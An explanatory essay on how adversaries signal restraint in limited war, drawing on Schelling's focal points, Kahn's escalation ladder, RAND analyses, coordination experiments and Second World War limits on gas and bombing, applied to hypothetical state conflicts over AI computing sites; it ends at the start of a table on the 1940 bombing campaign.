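# Which lines make restraint visible in war, and which would be seen in conflicts over AI

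## How enemies can limit a war without talking

In a limited war, at least one side withholds force it could use. It may leave a weapon unused, halt its troops at a border, or bomb one sort of target and leave another alone. Within those limits, the fighting can be as fierce as in any other war. Most wars are limited to some degree. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 monograph from the American research organisation RAND, points out that even in the worst periods of the Second World War the combatants usually kept out of neutral territory and left certain weapons unused. A briefing from NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, quotes a narrower definition, in which adversaries observe mutual restraints and bargain through graduated military responses towards a settlement short of mutual destruction.

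Writing on limited war goes back to the years between the world wars, but Kilgour and Zagare (2007), in *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, trace most current thinking to the 1950s. They link it to unease with the Eisenhower administration's "New Look", a defence policy that relied heavily on the threat of nuclear retaliation. If an all-out war would ruin both sides, people had reason to ask how a smaller war might be kept from growing.

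Enemies can seldom negotiate limits while they fight, because they distrust each other, they may have no working channel of communication, and events move faster than diplomats. They are left with tacit bargaining, which means reaching an understanding through actions and expectations, without an explicit agreement. For this to work, restraint has to be legible, meaning that the other side can recognise it from what the attacker hits and what the attacker spares. But a country that has lost half its airfields may not know whether its enemy is holding back, has run short of bombs, or will attack the other half later.

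According to limited-war theory, an enemy recognises restraint when it follows a difference in kind, such as a border, a type of weapon or a class of target, but misses it when it is only a matter of degree. In a conflict over AI, a state that struck a rival's data centres but spared its engineers, or hit government computing but left commercial sites alone, would be relying on the rival to recognise the distinction.

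### War as a bargain

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) observed that very few conflicts are pure opposition. A war of complete extermination would be, but in any other war both sides prefer some outcomes to others, particularly those that leave them something to live in afterwards. Schelling compared war to a strike, in which a union does not win by bankrupting the employer and may succeed most if the strike never takes place.

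He took the point further in *Arms and Influence* (1966), which is excerpted at length in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). In a limited war, he wrote, the two sides bargain over both the outcome and how they fight. Firms may compete through advertising but not on price. Street gangs may settle on fists and stones but not knives. Armies take prisoners partly out of decency and partly because live prisoners can be exchanged.

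Most of the bargaining over how to fight is tacit, and nothing enforces the resulting limits except the prospect that the other side will respond in kind or that all restraint will collapse. Armies that communicate only through their actions have, in Schelling's phrase, "little room for fine print", whereas negotiators with time and lawyers could draw a ceasefire line of any shape almost anywhere. Each side proposes limits through the pattern of its own attacks, so the limits must be simple and use distinctions that both sides already know.

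### Why a limit must differ in kind

Schelling based the argument on ordinary haggling. Two parties who both want a deal usually have a range of terms that each would accept rather than walk away. Every point in that range is unstable, because at least one party would concede more to save the deal, and the other often knows it. Each party's best move depends on what it thinks the other expects it to do, and so on without end. People reach such agreements all the time, even though logic alone doesn't determine the terms.

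Thomas Schelling proposed that enemies can limit a war without talking by converging on a focal point, an option people choose because each expects the others to find it obvious. He concluded from informal questionnaires, in which people had to match one another's answers without communicating, that this happens reliably enough to base a theory on.

An option that differs only by degree from its neighbours makes a poor focal point. Someone who has been demanding 60 per cent can drop to 50 and hold there, but if they drop to 49, the other side will assume more concessions are coming and wait for them. Similarly, if retreating troops fall back to a river, both armies expect them to make a stand there. If they fall back a mile past it, there is no other obvious place to stop. The river also helps the advancing army, which can push that far without its enemy concluding that it means to take everything.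 The argument for stopping at such a place is the rhetorical question "If not here, where?", which is persuasive because nobody has a good answer.

Schelling's main conclusion about war, which he drew from this, was that limits enemies find with little or no talk have to differ in kind from the alternatives. In the Second World War, both sides could guess the rule "no gas", while "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and on whom. The United States kept to a similar limit when it aided the French in Indochina by sending material but no people. Schelling thought that adding air support could still have looked like a limited step, because aircraft are a distinct category of force, but that a limited *amount* of air support would not have suggested any particular limit. A government can show that it means to stay out of a ground war by sending no ground troops, but if it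 sends some, it is far harder to convey a ceiling on how many will follow.

Schelling also concluded that enemies who cannot trade proposals have to take the limits that geography and circumstance offer, which may favour one side or inconvenience both. The Formosa Strait, for example, became the line between the Communist and Nationalist forces of China. He put this down partly to the military advantage that water gives a defender, and partly to how obvious the line is, because an island is a single unit and a coast is hard to miss. Had the Nationalists kept a piece of the mainland, or lost a piece of the island, he thought the resulting line would have been unstable. The side that does worse out of an obvious limit accepts it because the realistic alternative is no limit. A government that wants a favourable limit therefore works mainly before the fighting starts, by making some distinction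 prominent.

Only a few possible limits stand out, so combatants who break one may not find another that both sides can recognise in time. Schelling thought this helps such limits hold, because a government may accept a limited defeat rather than take the first step outside them. It is also a reason to be careful about retaliation. An attack in one place at least suggests that place as a limit. If the victim hits back somewhere else, by a method of its own choosing, the original attacker must guess what the new limits are meant to be, and may guess wrong. Schelling described the problem as "a lumpy, discrete world", in which combatants recognise differences of quality better than differences of quantity.

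He claimed only that the argument indicates where to look for a limit, not how likely two enemies are to find one. He saw no assurance that the next war would produce limits in time, so he wanted governments to prepare by keeping channels open, having some idea of who could send and receive messages, and practicing a little with mediators. An adversary might refuse all of this. A government may be more willing to start a war if it believes the war could stay limited, so its rival has a motive to keep the prospect of war as frightening as possible.

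Even then, Schelling argued, one side can do some of the coordinating alone. He imagined two people on a plane, one of whom remarks that if they ever had to find each other on the ground, they should head for the highest hill. The other thinks this is stupid and hates climbing. If the engine fails a minute later and they land apart, both will still walk to the hill, because it is the only meeting place either has heard suggested. A state that announces a limit similarly gives both sides a point to coordinate on, whether or not the enemy replies.

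### Thresholds, and who can see them

A threshold is a line whose crossing at least one side sees as a change in the kind of conflict. Richard Smoke, who studied five conflicts from the Seven Years' War to the Spanish Civil War in *War: Controlling Escalation* (1977), called such a line a "saliency". He defined escalation, in a passage quoted by Kirkus Reviews, as an action that "crosses a saliency which defines the current limits of a war". He added the condition that the actor cannot know the full consequences, above all how its own move and the enemy's reply may combine to push both sides across further lines. The reviewer found this barely penetrable, and complained that Smoke ended with few general rules and left analysts to work out the framework of each conflict afresh. That is a fair complaint about a theory of escalation, but the lack of general rules is roughly what one would expect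 if Schelling was right that the available lines come from the particular situation.

RAND defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold one or more participants consider significant. More bombing is therefore escalation only when at least one participant believes the conflict has changed in kind.

The phrase "one or more" means that a line can count as a saliency even if only one side sees it. Kilgour and Zagare, who build a mathematical model of limited conflict, set a stricter test. Both sides must have complete and accurate information about whether anyone has crossed the line, and crossing it must mean a substantial escalation. A line that only one side sees is enough to start an escalation, because that side will react when the other crosses it unknowingly. But it cannot support an understanding, since the other side can keep to it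 only by luck.

According to RAND, thresholds exist only in the minds of the actors. Both sides see some of them in much the same way, such as an international border or the first use of a nuclear weapon, but others matter greatly to one side and go unnoticed by its enemy.

NATO crossed a line its planners had not seen in 1995, during Operation Deliberate Force, its air campaign against the Bosnian Serb Army. Late in the campaign, the US Navy fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at an air-defence target in western Bosnia. The planners chose the missile for purely practical reasons, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw its use as a major escalation. They drew a similar conclusion when NATO began suppressing air defences in the west of the country as well as the east, a routine step for the alliance once it had enough aircraft. NATO allies also disagreed about what counted as escalation. Italy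 refused to host American F-117 stealth fighters because it considered the deployment highly escalatory, while US commanders saw little political difference between a 2,000-pound bomb from an F-117 and one from an F-16.

This episode partly supports Schelling's claim. The Serb leaders did react to differences in kind, a new type of weapon and a new region, but those differences were not meant as messages. An attacker can cross a conspicuous line without intending to signal anything, and the enemy will still interpret it as a signal.

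Davis and Stan (1984), in *Concepts and Models of Escalation*, reviewed the open Soviet military literature and concluded that Soviet planners did not appear to regard chemical weapons as escalatory in the way they regarded nuclear ones. Whether to use them seemed to be closer to a tactical question. A Western government that expected both sides to stop short of using gas in a European war might have been relying on a limit the Soviets did not recognize.

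Better intelligence would help only up to a point. RAND notes that the belief an analyst wants to discover often does not exist until the event happens. American leaders might not know how they would respond to the deliberate destruction of a US satellite until it occurred.

### Whether an enemy can read smaller steps

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, saw more than a handful of places where a war could stop. His 1965 book *On Escalation* describes a ladder of conflict with forty-four rungs and six thresholds, by The Harvard Crimson's count (1965). The bottom rung is an "ostensible crisis" that neither side takes very seriously, and the top is "spasm war", in which a nation fires everything it has. According to the British magazine Prospect, Kahn had earlier written as though escalation would probably run out of control, but the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962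 suggested that leaders could manage a nuclear confrontation one step at a time.

For Kahn's 44-rung ladder to work, an enemy would have to be good at telling the rungs apart. But Kahn spaced them unevenly, sorting them into seven groups with a named break between each group and the next, as the diagram in Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Managing Crises in the Information Age* (2022) shows.

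| Group of rungs | Rungs | Break at the top of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis manoeuvring | 1–3 | Don't rock the boat |
| Traditional crises | 4–9 | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| Intense crises | 10–20 | No nuclear use |
| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | Central sanctuary |
| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | Central war |
| Military central wars | 32–38 | City targeting |
| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | None |

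The "central sanctuary" is the homeland of each superpower. Kahn writes, in text reproduced in Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, that an attacker who stays out of it observes "a salient threshold" between the homeland and everything else. He also compared escalation to a department store with seven floors, where leaders choose among the goods on one floor before they consider changing floors. This comparison brings Kahn closer to Schelling, because the floors differ in kind.

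They differ in what happens on a single floor, where some rungs mark a change in what the attacker hits and others a change in amount. In the group of exemplary attacks, the aggressor first strikes an empty mountain top or desert, then military forces, then property such as bridges and dams, and then people. A victim could tell those apart. Other rungs are harder to distinguish. Kahn has governments evacuating about 20 per cent of their city populations on one rung, about 70 per cent on another and 95 per cent on a third. Rung 35 is a salvo against a small but significant portion of the enemy's forces, and rung 36 is an attack on a significant portion of its first-strike forces and perhaps some of the rest. To tell rung 35 from rung 36, a general under nuclear attack would have to count the losses, sort them by type and guess what the attacker had meant to leave standing.

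A case study and a survey suggest that people can nonetheless put fairly fine steps in order. The Georgetown Security Studies Review article compares Russia's path into Ukraine, from the massing of troops through the invasion to the annexations of autumn 2022, with the rungs of Kahn's ladder. It finds that events mostly followed the ladder, with a few rungs out of order or missing. *Evaluating Escalation* draws on a survey of foreign policy experts from several countries and finds that they place actions higher on the ladder when these are more visible and involve more physical presence.

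Neither result fully answers the question. An analyst who matches events to rungs afterwards already knows how the conflict unfolded. Experts filling in a survey are told what each action is, whereas a government under attack has to work it out from incomplete information. If the experts place more visible actions higher on the scale because of that visibility, their rankings fit Schelling's argument.

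RAND objects to the escalation ladder on two grounds. First, it ranks acts that have no agreed order. Nobody can say in general, for example, whether the first conventional bombing of a city outranks the first gas attack on a military target. Second, people cannot fall up a ladder, but escalation can happen by accident and is usually easier to continue than to reverse. RAND prefers the image of a climber working down a treacherous slope. The Strategy Bridge's *Reconstructing the Ladder* allows that some stretches may be more slippery than planners expect and others stiffer.

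The strongest doubts about small steps concern a proposal by Schelling himself. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, he advised President Kennedy that if the United States used nuclear weapons, it should choose its strikes for what they would convey about risk and resolve, and treat the destruction of the targets as incidental. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin 2026) argues that the Soviets might have mistaken such a demonstration for the start of a full attack, and would then have had every incentive to reply massively. Paul Nitze, a senior American defence official of the period, illustrated the objection with numbers many years later. If one side uses 3 weapons, the other might use 6, the first then uses 12, and at some point somebody decides to abandon limited steps and launch a full strike first. That sequence has no obvious stopping point of the kind a river provides.

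Gavin also holds Schelling's ideas partly responsible for the bombing of North Vietnam, which the Johnson administration escalated gradually in the hope of changing Hanoi's behaviour. The campaign did not end Hanoi's support for the insurgency in the South. This is weak evidence about whether enemies can read such signals, since Hanoi may have understood the signal and decided to go on fighting.

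### What a state spares and what it will answer

Discussions of restraint often confuse limits with red lines. A limit is a restraint that a side places on its own attacks. A red line is an act by the other side that a state says it will answer with force or another penalty. People confuse the two because the same border or weapon can serve as both, but a government can have either without the other.

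Beijing's great sensitivity to a Taiwanese declaration of independence, one of RAND's examples of a threshold, is a red line without a matching limit. The declaration would be a political act, and China does not spare any target by objecting to it. A country can also observe a limit without drawing a red line. Its air force may quietly leave an enemy city alone without threatening to respond if the enemy bombs one of the country's own cities.

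RAND's advice to American commanders follows the same division. They should find out where the enemy's thresholds are, and either respect them or cross them knowingly. They should also state which enemy acts the United States would regard as seriously escalatory, as it did in the Gulf War of 1991 when it warned Saddam Hussein against using chemical weapons. RAND adds that threats may not be enough against an enemy that fears for its survival. Such an enemy must also have some confidence that American forces will respect the critical thresholds if it does.

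An enemy has to judge whether a state means the red lines it announces, but every raid gives new evidence of the limits the state keeps in practice. Some red lines become visible only when someone crosses them. Syrian artillery had often fired on Israeli military outposts, and the Israelis had always answered with ground fire. When the Syrians shelled civilians in late 1964, Israel sent aircraft. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling reports having heard that an important consideration was wanting to answer one departure from routine with another. Each side had been keeping a limit, and Israel's response showed the Syrians that they would be punished for breaking theirs.

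Kilgour and Zagare's model suggests why limits depend on red lines. One player, Challenger, can demand a change to the status quo. The other, Defender, can concede, resist at the same level, or escalate across a line that both can see. If Defender resists at the same level, Challenger chooses whether to cross the line, and Defender can then respond. Kilgour and Zagare assume that both players prefer peace to a limited conflict and a limited conflict to an all-out one.

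When each player knows the other's preferences, limited conflict never occurs. Either Challenger stays quiet, or it makes its demand and Defender gives way at once. Limited fighting appears only when Challenger is unsure whether Defender will resist. Even then, Defender usually concedes when Challenger moves. Occasionally Challenger misjudges, meets resistance, and stops short of the line because it expects Defender to match any escalation. The paper lists the Cuban missile crisis and the Fashoda crisis of 1898 among real examples. The result does not hold when a government prefers a small war to the status quo, a case the paper treats as easy to explain. At least within the model, a war stays limited because Challenger expects a response to crossing the line, not because the line is perfectly visible.

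### How much a spared target tells the victim

The model assumes that both sides see the line, but a real victim has to infer from the pattern of attacks whether the attacker is respecting one. A small calculation with invented numbers shows what that inference depends on.

Suppose a country has 20 large computing sites, 12 belonging to the government and 8 to private companies, and an enemy begins to attack them. Before looking at the pattern, the victim gives even odds, 1 to 1, that the attacker is fighting a limited war. Bayes' rule gives the way to update that belief:

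posterior odds = prior odds × (chance of this pattern if the attacker is limited ÷ chance of this pattern if it is not)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Odds of *r* to 1 correspond to a probability of *r* ÷ (*r* + 1).

In one version of the attack, the enemy hits 3 of the 20 sites in no obvious pattern. The victim thinks a limited attacker would do this with probability 0.5 and an unlimited one with probability 0.25, since an unlimited attacker might well start small. The ratio of 2 turns even odds into odds of 2 to 1, so the victim's belief in restraint rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

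In another case, the enemy hits government sites and leaves all 8 commercial ones alone, though it could easily reach them. A limited attacker would do this with probability 0.9, and an unlimited attacker, who wants to destroy as much computing as possible, with probability 0.05. The ratio of the two probabilities is now 18, so belief that the enemy is a limited attacker rises to 95 per cent.

If the commercial sites instead mattered little to the war, even an unlimited attacker would probably leave them until later. The ratio would fall to 1.5 if the chance of that attacker sparing them at first were 0.6 and nothing else changed.

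| What the victim sees | Chance if limited | Chance if unlimited | Likelihood ratio | Belief in restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 sites hit | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 67% |
| A whole class spared, though a prize | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 | 95% |
| A whole class spared, though a low priority | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |

The bottom row ranks below the top one because sparing a category of targets that the attacker did not yet want to hit is weaker evidence of restraint than keeping the number of attacks low. Schelling's difference in kind makes a limit noticeable, but the victim will believe in it only if an attacker with no intention of holding back would have crossed it.

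The victim still has to notice that the enemy has spared a class of sites. If it has never sorted its sites into government and commercial, or if the two share buildings, it sees only that some sites are burning and others are intact, and it has to go back to counting them.

Weak evidence of restraint can grow stronger with time, because an unlimited attacker who leaves the commercial sites for later will eventually attack them. Suppose that after a month the chance that such an attacker would still be sparing them has dropped from 0.6 to 0.1, while a limited attacker's chance stays at 0.9. Continued sparing is then nine times as likely from a limited attacker, and a victim who started at even odds would be 90 per cent confident that the attacker is limited. But the victim has to wait out the month without retaliating, and may have fired back on the first night.

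A suspicious victim is harder to persuade. If it starts out thinking there is only a 10 per cent chance that the attacker is limited, the low count raises that probability to 18 per cent, and sparing the low-priority class raises it to 14 per cent. Even sparing the prize raises it only to 67 per cent.

The same calculation can also lower the victim's confidence in the attacker's restraint. In the case where the commercial sites are a prize, suppose the attacker hits one. A limited attacker would do that with probability 0.1, by mistake or after a change of heart, and an unlimited one with probability 0.95. A victim who began at even odds would now put the chance of restraint at about 10 per cent. A single stray missile can cause this drop, and the attacker may not know it has gone astray.

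## Experiments on coordination without communication

Schelling's argument about war depends on the claim that people can match one another's choices without talking. In a simple test of this claim, two players who cannot communicate each pick an option, and both win a prize if they pick the same one. Neither player cares which option it is.

Schelling tried problems of this kind on what he called an unscientific sample. Asked to name heads or tails, 36 people said heads and 6 said tails. When they had to meet a partner in New York with no agreed place or hour, most chose Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. He suspected that they chose the station because they lived in New Haven, Connecticut.

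Enemies looking for a limit have a harder problem, because each would usually prefer a different one.

### When the players want different things

Schelling changed the prizes to create a conflict of interest. If both players say heads, A gets $3 and B gets $2. If both say tails, A gets $2 and B gets $3. If they differ, neither gets anything. B would rather match on tails, but 15 of the 22 people in B's position chose heads, as did 16 of the 22 in A's.

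If a share *p* of the As and a share *q* of the Bs choose heads, the chance that a random pair will match is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Here that is 58 per cent, against 50 per cent if everyone had tossed a coin. The whole gain went to the As, who would have won $1.66 on average. The Bs would have won $1.25, the same as from coin tosses. Even so, each B had good reason to choose heads, which was worth $1.45 on average against those As, while tails was worth only 82 cents.

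A stronger cue produced more agreement. Schelling had three players, A, B and C, each write the three letters in some order. If all three lists matched, the player whose letter came first won $3, the second $2 and the third $1. Alphabetical order gives C the smallest prize, but 14 of 16 Cs wrote it, along with 9 of 12 As and 10 of 12 Bs. At those rates, all three would agree about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent by chance.

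In another problem, two players each claimed a share of $100 and got nothing if their claims totaled more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50. This is weaker evidence for focal points than it seems. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, point out that people may choose equal shares because they like equality or feel guilty about taking more, rather than because they are looking for an obvious choice to coordinate on. People are much less likely to choose heads because they prefer it for its own sake.

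In the problem closest to war, each participant played one of two opposing commanders on a map with roads, buildings and a single river. Each commander wanted as much land as possible and had to send troops to a line without knowing the other's orders. Overlapping lines meant a fight, and so did any appreciable gap between them. Fourteen people on each side drew their line exactly along the river. The other 15 people drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings of these people across sides would have avoided a clash.

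Schelling took this as emphatic support for the river, and it was indeed a player's best choice. But it worked only if both commanders chose it, and only about two-thirds of the players did. On these figures, roughly two pairs in five would have avoided a battle, which is far better than chance but much less reliable than real armies would want.

### One river and many roads

A road could also have served as the boundary, but the map had several roads and only one river. A player who settled on a road still had to guess which one.

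Schelling found the same thing when he varied the map in a problem where two parachutists have to find each other. If the map had many houses and one crossroads, people went to the crossroads. If it had one house and many crossroads, most went to the house. In one trial, the eleven people who chose the only house all met, while the four who chose crossroads picked four different ones. Uniqueness therefore matters more than prominence. Houses may be more noticeable than crossroads, but if there are three houses, two people who both think of a house will meet only one time in three. Similarly, an army that means to stop at the mountains has not given its enemy a clear limit if the country has three ranges.

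Extra information can also obscure a cue. In one of Schelling's problems, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to share a $25 tax without talking. If their offers fell short of $25, each would have to pay the full amount. Seven of the ten people on the lower income and five of the six on the higher one proposed shares in proportion to income, $10 and $15. The incomes are logically irrelevant, and the problem is the same as dividing $100, where nearly everyone chose halves, but mentioning them was enough to change the usual answer. When Schelling added family size, spending habits and other details, most people on both incomes went back to an equal split. In his account, the added details obscured the subtler cue of income and left only the cruder one of equality.

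Sixteen people is a small sample, but a later experiment with competing cues supports the same conclusion. As Isoni and colleagues describe it, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1992) dealt four cards each to two players, who could pool four aces to earn £10 and then had to divide the money. When each player held two aces, 95 per cent demanded £5. When one held three aces and the other held one, dividing the money in proportion to the aces would give £7.50 and £2.50, while an equal split would still give £5 each. About half the players on each side asked for £5. A third of those with one ace asked for only £2.50, but just 12 per cent of those with three asked for £7.50, and twice as many asked for £6. Players who asked for £6 got nothing if their partner asked for £5, because the two demands added up to more than £10.

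In war, both sides see more than the limit that one of them has in mind. A raid has a date, a weapon, a death toll and a list of targets, and the victim might take any of these to be the fact that matters. If Schelling's tax problem is a guide, the victim will tend to miss a limit that depends on combining several facts and infer a cruder one instead.

### How small differences in payoff break coordination

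Laboratory experiments later showed that conflicts of interest hurt coordination more than Schelling's results suggested. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, had pairs of players choose between options labelled X and Y. When both options paid each player $5, 76 per cent chose X, so a random pair would match 64 per cent of the time. When one option paid $5.10 to the first player and $5 to the second, and the other paid the reverse, the share choosing X fell to 52 per cent. The expected rate of matching fell to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent that tossing coins would give. With $6 in place of $5.10, the rate was 46 per cent, and with $10 it was 47 per cent.

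The result for ten cents is odd, because either player would have lost almost nothing by going along with X. Coordination failed because both sides tended to give way, with the players who stood to gain from X choosing it less often than the players who stood to lose. With larger differences, coordination failed again because most players on both sides held out for the option that paid them more.

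Economists have two main explanations for how people play these games. In one, called team reasoning, a player asks which choice would work best for the pair if both followed the same rule. In the other, called level-*k* reasoning, a player assumes the opponent is slightly less sophisticated, guesses what they would do and picks the best reply. Team reasoners would go to the river whichever side it favoured. Level-*k* players may try to outguess each other as soon as their interests diverge, and Crawford and colleagues thought the pattern of failures in their experiments fitted this account.

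Perhaps people don't think hard about ten cents, or about money they will never receive. In one game, whose instructions Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich reproduce in their web appendix, participants were only asked to imagine playing against a University of Chicago student. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, tested whether larger sums would help people coordinate. They recruited 288 students at the University of East Anglia and split them into six groups of 48. Each student chose once, by putting a slip marked A or B into an envelope.

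Higher stakes helped people coordinate only when a match paid both players the same. In those groups, most students chose A, the obvious answer, at every level of stakes. The chance that a random pair would match was 75 per cent at 50p each, 72 per cent at £5, and 96 per cent at £15, where 47 of the 48 students chose A. In the other three groups, a match paid one player a fifth more than the other, with a match on A favouring one player and a match on B favouring the other. The chance of matching was then about 50 per cent whether the larger prize was 60p, £6 or £18.

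This suggests that limits in war would be hard to coordinate on, since the two sides almost always have such a reason. But A and X are weak cues, while a border or a river has a physical relation to each side. *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with cues more like these. Two players saw a nine-by-nine grid with a base for each of them and some discs worth money, and each privately claimed discs. If both claimed any of the same discs, they both got nothing. Otherwise, each kept what they had claimed. In some games each disc lay nearer to one base than to the other, and in others the layout gave no such hint.

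The review by Isoni and colleagues reports how much of the available money the players in the two-disc games could expect to collect:

| Values of the two discs | Each disc near one base | Layout gives no hint |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

Closeness clearly helped at 6 and 5, the ratio at which the letters had failed in both other experiments. It helped less as the stakes became more unequal, and at 10 and 1 the benefit was not statistically significant. Closeness also helped in games with four or eight discs, where players could leave discs near the middle of the table unclaimed to lower the risk of a clash.

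In the experiment with the discs, the result was unequal and the players also disagreed over which result they wanted. A later experiment separated these two factors. The same player got the larger prize wherever the two met, so they had no reason to disagree. Pairs agreed more often than when each wanted a different outcome, even with prizes as unequal as 17 and 4. An uneven limit may therefore be easier to agree on than one might expect, if the side that does worse has no better alternative.

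### Speaking first

A message can overcome a conflict of interest. In one of Schelling's problems, a player proposes the letter R, which pays that player best, and the organiser then forbids further talk. Five of eight proposers stuck with R, and eight of nine recipients also wrote it.

Cooper and colleagues (1993), also covered in the review, measured the effect with larger payoff differences. If the players matched in one way, a player called Row received 600 points and the partner 200. If they matched in the other way, these payoffs were reversed. Without any help, pairs reached the outcome that favoured Row in 19 per cent of games. This rose to 62 per cent when Row chose first but the partner did not learn the choice, and to 96 per cent when Row could send a non-binding message.

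This supports Schelling's advice that a state should announce a limit even if the enemy will not reply. It also shows that the side making the announcement benefits more, since Row got three times as much as the partner. But Row had no motive to lie, because a false message would have caused a mismatch and left both players with nothing, whereas a government might announce a limit it didn't intend to keep to catch its enemy off guard.

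When both sides can talk freely, obvious landmarks seem to matter less than Schelling expected. Isoni and colleagues (2014) gave players 90 seconds to make and revise claims on the discs in full view of each other. The players mostly made sure no money went to waste, then kept the shares as equal as they could. Closeness influenced only who got the larger share.

### From students to governments

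The players in most of these experiments have much in common, and are often students at one university reading the same instructions in their own language. Jackson and Xing (2014) ran a three-option game with players from India and the United States. Indians were more likely to follow a cue that pointed to an unequal outcome, while Americans responded more strongly to one that pointed to equal shares. Two governments could likewise both see a line clearly and still disagree about whether it was the one to stop at.

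Governments also know less about each other's aims than players who can see both sets of payoffs. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) found that this ignorance did not help players coordinate, even though a player who cannot tell whether there is a conflict has less reason to fight over it. Players who knew only their own payoffs still acted on them, although this could not help them coordinate, and the cues then did little good. The evidence on committees is more encouraging. When Sitzia and Zheng (2019) had pairs play some of these games against other pairs, they chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the payoffs were close.

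A more serious difference is that players in most of these games gain nothing by ignoring a line they can see. A commander who crosses the river loses along with the enemy. Governments, however, can sometimes benefit from not having noticed a line. Schelling came close to this situation in a version of the parachutist problem in which A knew where B had landed, B did not know where A was, and both knew this. Most of the Bs sat still, and nearly all the As walked the whole way to them. The Bs' ignorance was real, but a government that could fake ignorance would have the same advantage.

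In *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, Isoni and Sugden (2025) changed the rules so that players who claimed the same disc lost only that disc and kept the rest of their claims. A player could therefore never do worse by claiming everything, and between 35 and 63 per cent did so, depending on the game. Most of the others claimed one of the most nearly equal shares. Players were also more likely to claim discs near them than distant ones, so many had evidently noticed the layout. A player who claimed every disc may have missed the cue, or seen it and claimed everything anyway. A government whose enemy has just crossed a line is similarly unsure whether the enemy saw it.

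## Gas, submarines and city bombing in the Second World War

Britain and Germany had each pledged before the Second World War not to use poison gas first, not to let their submarines sink merchant ships without ensuring the safety of the people on board, and not to bomb undefended civilians and cities. The ban on gas held between them until the end of the war. By October 1939, German submarines were largely ignoring the rule protecting people on British merchant ships, and the limit on bombing collapsed over the summer of 1940.

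Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, compares gas, submarine warfare and city bombing because the same two governments faced each other in all three cases. The stakes were the same in each case, so they cannot explain why one limit survived. Horror and usefulness do not easily explain it either, because between the wars the public condemned all three methods as inhumane and governments thought all three had military value.

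The limits with stronger legal backing did not always last longer. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the first use of gas, and when the war began, Britain and Germany exchanged pledges to keep to it. The submarine rule entered international law in 1930, and both countries reaffirmed it in the London Protocol of 1936. Governments never concluded a treaty on bombing, though Britain considered giving up the naval blockade, its most effective weapon at sea, in exchange for one. The two sides had only an understanding on bombing, reached as the war began, but it outlasted the submarine rule by several months.

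### "No gas" and "some gas"

Schelling contrasted the single rule "no gas" with the many possible versions of "some gas". In the passages that Isegoria reprints, he listed several: gas used only against soldiers, only by the defender, only in shells, or only after a warning. He allowed that some of these made sense and that many might have been fairer to both sides. But each government would have had to guess which rule the other had in mind, and a wrong first guess might have spoiled the chance of any limit. He gave the Geneva Protocol little credit beyond supplying a rule that both sides could keep if they chose, under threat of retaliation in kind.

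Diplomats had earlier chosen between the two kinds of rule. According to Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence*, a subcommittee of experts at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon and forbidding its use only against cities and other large groups of non-combatants. Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, pushed through an absolute ban on first use instead. The other delegates agreed partly because they thought the ban was neither new nor important. It echoed an 1899 declaration against asphyxiating shells, which nobody had developed at the time, and it left everyone free to prepare for gas warfare. The Washington treaty never came into effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol. If the experts had prevailed, the rule for gas in 1939 would have been much the same as the rule for bombs.

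Price (1995) points out in *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo* that most states joined the Geneva Protocol with a reservation that they would no longer consider themselves bound towards any power that broke it. Under this reservation, a single breach could have ended the limit between two enemies. Several breaches and apparent breaches occurred, but none ended it.

During the invasion of Poland, Polish troops defending the Jaslo bridge used mustard gas and caused several German casualties. German commanders assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it. Legro notes that they were right, but seem to have relied more on hope than analysis. The German Foreign Ministry wanted to use the incident for propaganda, but General Halder quickly stopped it. In the summer of 1941, German units sent in five reports of Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds. The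 military leadership conceded that the Soviets had perhaps dropped a single gas bomb, and otherwise ignored the matter.

The Allies behaved similarly. In December 1943, German aircraft bombing the Italian port of Bari hit the *John Harvey*, an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in case Germany started a gas war. About 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers, many of them from the contaminated water and air. The Allies censored the news and had doctors describe the wounds only in general terms. At Anzio, also in Italy, a German shell hit a depot containing Allied gas munitions, and a cloud drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German opponent that it was an accident, and the German officer believed him, even though a lie would have put the German at a disadvantage.

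These governments preserved an all-or-nothing limit by refusing to count the exceptions, even though a single exception could have ended it. Both sides wanted to keep the limit, so each pretended, or nearly pretended, not to have seen the other cross it, whereas a player in the laboratory might gain by pretending not to have seen a line at all. It helped that the incidents were rare. Twelve wounded men on a front of millions could be the result of a local blunder, and a government that wanted to believe so had little evidence against it.

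### How the limit on bombing failed in 1940

The understanding on bombing required attackers to distinguish soldiers and war industry from everyone else. Most governments accepted that people who took a direct part in the war effort were fair targets. But the arms works, railways and fuel plants of western Germany stood in or beside towns, as many of Britain's did, so an air force could bomb a city and still claim to be following the rule.

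| Date in 1940 | What happened | How the other side responded |
|---|---|---|
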